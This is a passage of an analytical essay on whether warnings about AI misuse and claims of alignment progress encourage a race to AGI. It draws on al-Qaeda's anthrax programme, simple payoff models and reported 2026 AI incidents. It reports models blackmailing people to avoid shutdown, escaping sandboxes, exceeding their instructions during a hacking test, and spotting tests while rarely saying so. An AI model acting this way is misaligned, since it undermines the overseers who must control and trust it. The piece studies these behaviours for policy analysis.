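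### Al-Zawahiri's message

The best-documented case of a misuse warning attracting a user is al-Qaeda's interest in biological and chemical weapons. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

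Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, quote the message at length. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found it on one of two computers he had bought in Kabul. The seller claimed they had been stolen from Atef's office. The chain of custody is poor, but other evidence supports the message. Letters to al-Zawahiri from a Pakistani microbiologist working for him turned up at a half-built laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp. The timing also fits, since the Long War Journal (2005) reports that al-Qaeda's ruling council approved the project on 7 May, three weeks after the message.

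It is less clear that the warnings caused the programme. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on weapons of mass destruction to a longstanding ambition, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought the group became interested after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade a colleague, and saying the enemy feared a weapon was a good way to recommend it.

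But according to the Long War Journal, al-Zawahiri also complained that al-Qaeda had been slow to see how effective chemical and biological weapons were, as opposed to nuclear ones. Most likely, al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon of mass destruction and its enemies' worries helped it choose which kind. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its biological programme, which seems right in the narrower sense that this concern influenced its choice of weapon.

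Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US secretary of defence. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

The programme achieved little. Al-Qaeda gave it the code name "Yogurt" and a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and he complained about money until al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in science, took over and worked in Kandahar until the American invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

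The Deccan Herald reported a more alarming assessment, that al-Qaeda had both a laboratory and deadly strains of anthrax. Even that is well short of a weapon. Pita and Gunaratna point out that making and spreading anthrax takes a team of specialists, and that even the American and Soviet programmes had serious problems.

Such weapons were therefore not easy to make, at least for al-Qaeda, despite its enemy's repeated worry that they were. The warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to the weapons but could not give it the skills to make them. AGI warnings are more worrying partly because the founder of an AI company can hire experts and raise billions of dollars.

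Lewis and colleagues also describe a ban that drew attention to a weapon. When countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that the Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them. Calling for a ban on superintelligence risks drawing attention to it in the same way, although by 2026 most governments already considered AI valuable.

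### Four kinds of warning

The AI warning most like Cohen's is that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. It advertises the expertise that al-Qaeda could not hire, and it would appeal most to a small group with few scientists. Such a group would want to use an AI system but would have neither the means nor the need to build one. The warning could therefore encourage an attack without encouraging anyone to race to AGI.

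Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of publishing such information depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably know it already or will soon work it out, so publishing it may mainly help defenders. If they are many and unskilled, they may not think of even an obvious idea on their own. By this reasoning, a biological warning helps a terrorist more than it helps a government with its own weapons scientists.

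Warnings about cyberattacks advertise the ability to break into other people's computers and read or change the data on them. Criminals want this ability, and so do intelligence agencies, which can choose their targets and hope to stay hidden. An agency would also want a better model than its rivals have. So a cyber warning is more likely than a biological one to persuade a government that it should get the most capable AI first.

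Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a third kind of warning in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI could do their jobs. They worry that leaders will replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, that developers will secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others use, and that a few people will have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

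No other misuse warning contains such strong claims about control. A coup of this kind requires someone who can direct the AI, keep others from using it and keep control of it. The warning could tempt only a few people, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies, but they are the best placed to act on it.

Still, the warning about coups probably helps people who would resist a coup more than people who would attempt one. An ambitious president already knows that obedient soldiers are useful, but a legislator may never have thought of having AI systems inspected for secret loyalties, one of the precautions Davidson and his co-authors propose. Soldiers and officials can insist on such precautions as long as governments still depend on them.

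People who warn about loss of control describe the greatest ability of all, but it should appeal mainly to listeners who think they could control an AI that had it. These are likely to be well-funded AI companies and states with many good engineers.

### The cyber warnings of December 2026

AI models have now demonstrated the abilities behind the cyber warnings. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,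 2026).

The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping hackers, and nobody was defending the network during the test. The result therefore shows how capable the models would be if used by someone who could remove the safeguards, such as the developer, a government with the developer's cooperation, or someone who stole them. It does not show what an ordinary customer could make them do to a well-defended company.

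These models attacked because the testers told them to. The swarm of AI agents in the earlier OpenAI incident had much the same ability but attacked without being asked, so a spy chief would find the institute's demonstration far more attractive. A demonstration is also more convincing than a prediction, because testers can measure how well a model hacks on request, but nobody can show a sceptic a superintelligence escaping before it happens.

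The week's other warning was about encryption. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics but do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

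This is close to what Lewis and colleagues recommend, which is to disclose dangerous information in the way that most favors defenders over attackers. A bank can move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, but an attacker needs to know the specific weaknesses. Attackers still learned that there were weaknesses and that AI could find them. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, which also suggested that a third could.

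Secrecy also led to speculation and alarm. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts in which experts tried to work out which systems were at risk. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation about banks and the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official telling people not to hoard food.

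Secrecy can also make it harder to find out how bad a danger is. Lewis and colleagues report that in 2013, scientists withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin, because no antitoxin existed for it. Fewer laboratories could therefore work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Outside cryptographers will have the same difficulty judging the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found while the details stay secret.

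### What an agency, a defender and an investor learned

A foreign intelligence agency could learn from the joint statement that two American companies, and now the American government, had findings that might help them read other people's secrets. The agency would then have reason to steal the findings, try to reproduce them with its own AI, and keep copies of encrypted messages that it might later be able to read. The NSA says adversaries are already storing such messages. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, presumably because they expected attempts at theft.

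American agencies didn't have to seek access to the findings, because the companies had promptly reported them. Karnofsky expected security officials to respond to a warning by racing, but the NSA reportedly then tried to slow the research down. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens its efforts to a secret system of regulation. Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, relays a Reuters report that the agency was considering restrictions on using AI to study cryptography.

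However, the NSA would have reason to want limits even if it cared only about spying. An agency that breaks codes gains from a weakness only until others find and fix it, so it benefits when fewer people are looking. The reports therefore don't show whether the NSA wanted to protect American secrets, read foreign ones, or both. They contain no sign that it asked for the models to use in its own attacks, but a secret agency would try to keep such a request quiet.

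Anthropic and OpenAI opposed restrictions on their research. They pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Sam Altman had reasoned similarly about AGI before co-founding OpenAI.

The argument is stronger for cryptography than for AGI, because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the system before an attacker finds it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), also doubted that restraint would last. In a passage that Tsai reprinted, he said that OpenAI was telling its researchers to stop working on cryptography, and that this would help for a few months, until freely available models caught up.

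Defenders learned what to do without learning what was wrong. The NSA urged the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption and to design their systems to make changing algorithms easy (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the agency's call. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The internet company Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027, according to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026).

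That response was faster and more concrete than what the extinction warnings of September had produced. The comparison is a little unfair to people who warn about loss of control, because they ask countries to slow AI development and risk losing their lead, which is a bigger request than asking companies to spend some money replacing their encryption.

Investors seem to have thought mainly about who would be harmed and who would sell protection. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. We can't tell from these prices whether AI companies became more valuable. Shareholders would have learned that the companies' unreleased models could make discoveries that governments cared about, but they could have learned much the same from a press release about a mathematical breakthrough.

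### Are warnings about loss of control safer?

The earlier model of a race gives some support to the rule that someone who wants to avoid starting a race should warn about loss of control and say little about misuse. Suppose a misuse warning convinces a listener that winning AGI, or losing it to a rival, matters a hundred times more than they had thought, but doesn't change their estimates of how likely or how bad a loss of control would be. If the rival has an even chance of building AGI, racing then has an expected gain of about 115. A warning about loss of control that the listener fully accepts turns this into an expected loss of 65.

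But many listeners accept only the claims about power and disaster, so they expect to gain 65 from racing. That is less than 115, but still enough to make them race. A misuse warning about a single harmful skill might make AGI seem only ten times more important. Racing would then have an expected loss of 7, so the listener would stay out. A warning about loss of control could be more dangerous to give to confident engineers than a misuse warning, because it describes much more power.

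Some listeners might want a system even if they believed nobody could control it. A weak state might threaten to release one, much as Szilard imagined a losing country threatening to set off its bombs. Bin Laden tried something like this when he claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons "as a deterrent". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, neither his chemical nor his nuclear programme was advanced enough to deter anyone. Such a bluff is more likely to work if the public already believes the weapon could kill everybody, and extinction warnings encourage that belief.

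An uncontrollable AI would still make a poor deterrent. A state can store a bomb until it decides to use it, but people who warn about loss of control doubt that an AI system would act only with its owner's permission. A state that believed them would be threatening its enemies with something that might escape at any time. A state that could build a superintelligence would probably also have safer ways to defend itself. Such a deterrent is more likely to appeal to a government that is desperate or bluffing.

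Misuse warnings can also do more good, because defenders learn from them what to protect. How much good they do depends on whether defenders can repair the weakness. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, note that programmers can usually fix a software flaw with some effort, while a weakness in the body's defences is often far harder to fix. They imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and that will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publicising it today would lengthen exposure from 20 years to 30 and raise the overall risk by 2.5% of its original level. The knowledge might not change what defenders do, since measures such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment work against many diseases.

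So a detailed warning about cyberattacks is easier to justify than one about biological attacks. Some of the repairs would also help if AI escaped control, because a swarm of rogue agents would have more trouble taking over the internet if companies had already secured their networks against human hackers. Someone who mainly fears loss of control may therefore have good reason to warn about cyberattacks too, particularly to officials who think rogue AI is science fiction.

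Misuse warnings also encourage companies to restrict access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. This keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals but leaves it with a few companies and one government. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this kind of exclusive access, and they recommend giving several institutions access to powerful systems so that no small group can use them alone. But each additional institution is another place where a spy could steal those systems. A foreign government that is shut out also has a new reason to build its own AI, since it knows that its rival has an ability it lacks.

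## How claims of progress on alignment make the prize look attainable

People who warn about misuse assume that somebody can direct a powerful AI system. Researchers who announce progress on alignment offer evidence for that assumption. They usually mean to reassure people, but their announcements also weaken the fear of losing control of AGI, which is the main reason some would-be builders hold back.

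In the earlier model of a race, a listener thinks the rival has an even chance of building AGI and puts the chance of losing control at 30%. The listener expects to lose 65 by racing. A company then announces a new alignment method, and the listener concludes that the chance of losing control is only 10%, whoever builds AGI. The listener now expects to gain 65 by racing, although the prize and the disaster are as large as before.

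The effect also depends on who has the method. In the table, which uses the same values as before, p is the chance that control fails if the listener builds AGI, and r is the chance that it fails if the rival does.

| Who has the new method | p | r | Net gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 0.3 | −65 |
| Both sides | 0.1 | 0.1 | +65 |
| Only the listener | 0.1 | 0.3 | +155 |
| Only the rival | 0.3 | 0.1 | −155 |

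A secret alignment method gives its owner the strongest reason to race, because it makes the owner's AGI safer while the rival's remains just as frightening. Sharing the method cuts the gain from 155 to 65, because losing to a careful rival is less bad than losing to a reckless one.

Good news about alignment changes the decisions only of people who were holding back out of fear. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says he thinks many people in the AI industry don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. Such people have little fear for alignment research to relieve. Others race mainly because of what their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simulated AI race in which participants' choices depended on their opponent's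 previous behaviour and on who was ahead, as well as on their own attitudes to risk. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

### What "aligned" can mean

Someone who says that alignment is improving may mean that AI systems obey their operators, that they are safe for everyone, or that today's methods will also work on much stronger systems. A listener only has to believe that the systems obey to see AGI as a prize they could use.

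An obedient system can still be dangerous to everyone except its operator, so a dictator could be encouraged by claims that a model's behavior is easy to change. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that simple training methods are very effective at changing how a model behaves. He added that this also made it "pretty easy" to produce an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude that was just as clever.

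Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and technical alignment by itself removes only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AGI. People could still use aligned AGI to dominate the world. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Rapid change could cause repeated disruptions until society collapsed, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems that follow instructions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that evidence against an AI takeover may make misuse more likely, which makes sense because a tyrant needs a system that people can steer.

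Alignment methods that work on today's models may not work on much stronger ones. Researchers can check today's models partly because they understand what the models write, and that check may fail once a model does things its overseers can't follow. A government that wants to dominate its rivals with far stronger AI might assume that the methods will keep working, especially if each new model behaves better than the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

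### Risk compensation

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, a tendency called risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to car-safety rules, such as the requirement to fit seat belts, by driving more dangerously. He thought extra deaths among pedestrians and others had cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect, and seat belts do save lives overall.

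Competition can make the effect larger. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and four colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. An alignment breakthrough lets a company build an equally capable system with less risk, or a more capable one with the same risk. A company that fears losing to its rivals will tend to choose more capability. This can cancel the safety benefit, leaving AI as dangerous as before even though every company knows how to make it safer.

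A safety breakthrough still reduces risk if companies are already building the most capable systems they can afford, because they can't afford to use it for more performance instead. A small safety advance may therefore help most when companies are reckless. Companies that are already fairly careful could build more capable systems than they do, and a small advance may tempt them to do so. In that case, only very large advances are guaranteed to make AI safer. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety breakthrough also helps researchers build more capable systems, which would bring back some of the risk.

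In Trager and colleagues' model, the breakthrough can also raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

The payoff model suggests that progress can raise the total risk more simply, by attracting a builder who would otherwise have stayed out. Suppose the rival has only a 20% chance of building AGI. If the listener holds back, the chance of disaster is 20% of 30%, or 6%. An alignment method that really cuts the chance of losing control from 30% to 10% gives the listener an expected gain of 8 from racing. The listener then builds AGI, and the chance of disaster rises to 10%.

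If the rival instead has an even chance of building, the same method lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to 10%, even though the listener now races. So when a real advance draws someone into a race, the total risk rises only if p after the advance exceeds q (the chance that the rival builds) times r before the advance. This is most likely when the rival would probably have held back and the advance is modest.

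False good news about alignment is much more dangerous. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of building AGI, and a listener races because they believe the chance that AGI causes disaster, p, is only 10%. If p is still 30%, the listener's decision to race doubles the overall chance of disaster from 15% to 30%.

Good news about safety can encourage either racing or restraint, depending on whether people learn that AI is less dangerous than they feared or that safety research is advancing quickly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger beyond that point is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. At levels in between, either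 can happen. Learning that the danger is low therefore favours racing, while faster safety research favours restraint because firms give up less by waiting for it.

For example, suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and the danger is constant once they pass the safe limit. If they can safely go at half speed, both are better off staying at that speed than racing when the danger exceeds 5% a year. If they can safely go at 90% of full speed, that threshold falls to 1% a year.

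### What researchers have claimed

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), they planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that year that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company had broken its promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power.

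By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" (Leike, 2026). His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. In these audits, Anthropic's models had improved a great deal between May and November 2025. With some extra training data, researchers had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour that had included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

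Leike also cautioned that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet superhuman, and he called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. His team had made little progress on tasks where it is hard to say what a good answer is. He still hoped to build an automated alignment researcher, much the same plan as in 2023. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, likewise combines the warning in its title with the view that most current models are pretty well aligned.

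Some researchers have become much less worried about AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower figure assumed no further progress on alignment. In the payoff model, a listener whose rival has an even chance of building AGI should race if the chance of losing control is below 20%, so an investor whose estimate fell as much as Dalrymple's could switch from holding back to racing. However, extinction is not quite the same as loss of control, and Dalrymple was not proposing to build AGI. Transformer points out that a 5% chance of extinction could still make AI the greatest threat humanity faces.

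Anthropic's risk ratings are easy to misread as good news. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from its model Claude Mythos 5 as "very low". In August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The next month Anthropic said it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. In November it rated the new Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low" too, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone who saw only the November rating might not realise that it was worse than June's.

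Researchers tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) reported the improvement under the headline *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. An intelligence agency reading that headline would see a model that is now both better at finding weaknesses in software and easier to control.

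But the model often suspected that it was being tested. The AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment test. Anthropic used a narrower measure, how often awareness of a test influenced what the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

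A good test result is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because researchers can't rely on models to reveal when they suspect a test. This matters most to a listener planning to use the model where nobody is testing it. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave just as well at other times. Leike thought in January that test awareness had played a fairly small part in the improvements of 2025, and when Anthropic removed training data that made Opus 4.5 suspicious, the model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned. But IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, recognised tests 80% of the time and said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

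### Alignment as an argument for speed

Advocates of racing use hopes for alignment to support their case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that many of them accept that AGI could take over, but answer that people should solve alignment first and then build only aligned systems. Leading AI companies promote this answer. Some advocates add that alignment researchers need more capable AI, both to study and to use as a research tool. If so, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, so there would be less to gain from waiting.

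A race could undermine the alignment progress that seemed to justify it. If companies develop AI twice as fast, alignment researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to stop if it is.

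Donald Trump and Scott Bessent argued openly for speed in the autumn of 2026, but their reasons didn't depend on progress in alignment. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December because he expected current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His decision shows that optimism can reduce the effort people put into safety, but not that it makes people build AGI faster. Better evidence of that would be an investor's memo or government meeting minutes in which somebody cites a safety result as the reason to speed up.

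Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that alignment research might give people a false sense of security, make them more willing to move forward because they are more confident they can control their AI, or help a malicious person who wants an obedient system. He still thinks the work is worth doing.

### The case for announcing progress

Alignment progress lowers the chance of disaster for whoever builds AGI. If the rival is certain to build it, the listener in the model will race whether the chance of losing control is 30% or 10%. Progress then cuts the chance of disaster by two-thirds without drawing anyone new into the race. So the more certain a race is, the stronger the case for publishing alignment methods. Karnofsky hopes that companies such as Anthropic will develop safety measures cheap enough for their competitors to adopt. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president,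 which gives him a large financial interest in its success, but the argument doesn't depend on his being impartial.

Safety research may still achieve much less than an agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing laboratories with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from an illustrative scenario. Requiring all three to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5% would lower the chance to about 54%. A common limit on the computing power they put into making AI more capable would lower it to about 4%, because they would take 69 months instead of 18 to get through the most dangerous period.

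Alignment research could also make such a limit easier to agree on. Countries are more likely to accept one if they can check each other's systems, and researchers who learn to audit models for their own companies could do the same for inspectors. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that a leading country could also trade its technical knowledge, sharing some discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. In the paper's model, such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the countries falls within a certain range.

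Sharing safety discoveries could also backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country that is behind, and only moderately hostile to the leader, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A discovery that makes AI safer may also make it more capable, so sharing it could help that country catch up and end its restraint. Inspections could mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the inspectors. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access to the models, including their internal workings.

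Hiding progress would also be dishonest, and anyone who found out would have less reason to believe the researchers' warnings. Leike wrote that it is important to be honest about "what is and isn't working", and hiding failures would be dishonest too. Secrecy wouldn't remove the temptation to race either, since the company that made the discovery would still know about it.

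## Wordings meant to convey the danger without advertising the prize

People who warn about AGI cannot change how much it would be worth to its owner, but they can choose which claims to make. Several people have looked for wordings that would frighten potential builders more than tempt them. A good wording would weaken at least one of the five premises that lead a listener to race: that AGI could overpower humanity, that someone could direct it, that one controller could get it first, that this controller would stay in command, and that the gain would be worth the risk.

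### Karnofsky's lists

Holden Karnofsky's story about the friend who misses the danger comes from his guide on Cold Takes for people who want to spread messages about AI. In it, he describes two messages that he thinks are risky on their own and six that he would like more people to understand.

| Message | Karnofsky's view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI matters enormously and may come soon | Risky alone | Many people respond by wanting to build it before others do |
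| AI could be dangerous, with little about how | Risky alone | "Dangerous" suggests "powerful", and people who don't understand the problem may decide too early that it has gone away |
| Misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans | Spread | It could harm the people who build it, which is a reason to go slowly and work together |
| AI systems could deceive the people testing them | Spread | Bad behaviour may become rarer only because the systems have learned to hide it |
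| Developers should show that a system is safe before they deploy it | Spread | Public pressure to meet safety standards could matter a great deal |
| Alignment research is good for society | Spread | Most people can't do this work, but they can help to make it respected |
| Companies and governments may have to act in unusual ways | Spread | Commercial success and benefiting humanity are different goals |
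| Humanity is not ready for this | Spread | People should feel careful and humble, not excited about getting rich |

The two risky messages support premise 1 and leave the listener to supply the other premises. Of the other six messages, those about conflict with all humans and about deception discourage racing most, because they cast doubt on premises 2 and 4. A demand for proof of safety doesn't challenge the premises, but it makes racing slower and more expensive. Praise for alignment research could even encourage a builder by making control look attainable.

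Karnofsky doesn't think slogans can convey the danger without advertising the prize. He wants listeners to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he expects that to take repeated conversations with someone they already trust. He called his own series about AI "The Most Important Century" partly because he thought a time frame would excite other people more than the ones who worried him most. He discussed misaligned AI before how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't ask for them. He isn't sure he got the balance right, and he reports no measurements of how his readers reacted.

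### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their warning in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept premise 1 in its strongest form but reject premises 2 and 4, since nobody can stay in command if everyone is dead. The word "anyone" also makes premise 3 irrelevant, because it implies that whoever finishes first gains nothing.

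The warning that AGI is certain to kill everyone is the strongest of the proposed wordings for a listener who believes it completely. In the earlier model of a race, a listener who is certain that a rival will build AGI can usually ignore the size of the disaster when deciding whether to race. But if AGI is certain to kill everyone, there is no chance of a prize, so racing only lowers the listener's payoff by 20.

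The deterrent weakens quickly if the listener is only half convinced. If a founder thinks a rival is 90% likely to build AGI and that disaster is 50% likely whoever builds it, racing has an expected gain of 25. Many founders think someone else will almost certainly build AGI, so Yudkowsky and Soares could persuade them that the danger is enormous and still not stop them from racing.

The book's title also leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that the superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods and understanding. A founder who believes in a new method can accept the whole argument and keep building. Others reject the argument outright, including the AGI developer Ben Goertzel, who calls it "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

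The idea that fear of losing control can restrain governments has some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a moratorium on superintelligence serves a country's interest if its leaders think losing control would be harmful enough. The paper cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and a 2024 agreement to set up a network of AI safety institutes. Both followed the public warnings of 2023, but neither required a country to slow down, so they are weak evidence that fear would make a country do so.

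### The Trojan horse race

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wants people to stop assuming that a race is worth winning just because others are running it. She compares this to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, because playing chess well wins them nothing.

Grace (2026) thought this distinction was too subtle to remember, so *AI as a Trojan horse race* offers an analogy instead. Several cities are dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that its enemies will get one first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull in horses doesn't give a city a reason to want the biggest one in its own square.

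This wording casts doubt on premises 2 and 4 without denying them. It also challenges the step from "our rivals are racing" to "we should race". Advocates of racing use that step to justify endangering other people and giving up on agreements. But the picture openly includes a prize, since the horse may be full of treasure.

How well the picture deters a listener depends on how likely the soldiers are. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game in which two players each have ten units of wealth and can spend one unit on building. If only one player builds, that player takes the other's ten, but any building brings a 50% chance that both players lose everything. The table gives the first player's expected gain or loss.

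| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player holds back | −10 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster is d, building alone is worth 9 − 20d. This is positive when d is below 45%, so each player should then build regardless of what the other does. If the other player builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10d and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better until d reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other. A city that is sure its rivals will open their gates should therefore leave its own horse outside only if it is at least 90% sure that the horse is full of soldiers. Grace points out that the numbers are invented, but they show why the picture works better on people who think their rivals might stop.

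Grace also modeled a race against a rival that puts all its effort into speed. In this model, half of each side's safety work also protects the other side, and unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Even so, with the values she chose, a player did best by putting everything into safety and letting the rival win, because losing to a rival with some safety was better than winning with none. She doubts that her models are very good, and claims only that they make it less obvious that racing is worthwhile.

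The metaphor has two flaws. First, a confident engineer will reply that the Trojans should have looked inside the horse before bringing it in, and will see alignment research as a way to do that. Second, only Troy fell, which suggests that a city is safe if it refuses its own horse. An uncontrolled AGI would kill people in every country, including those that held back. In the earlier model, a listener who expects to lose 65 by racing would raise that estimate to 215 if they wrongly concluded that a rival's disaster would stay in the rival's country. The metaphor therefore makes restraint look better than it is and gives the listener less reason to try to stop anyone else.

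Grace had used a more accurate image three years earlier, in an essay for Time. In it, a crowd stands on thin ice, with "abundant riches on the far shore". Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because they think Bob might sprint too and would be clumsier. If the ice breaks, everybody falls in. This image makes the riches more obvious than the Trojan horse does, but it also shows that people can have them without racing.

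### Jobs and children in place of extinction

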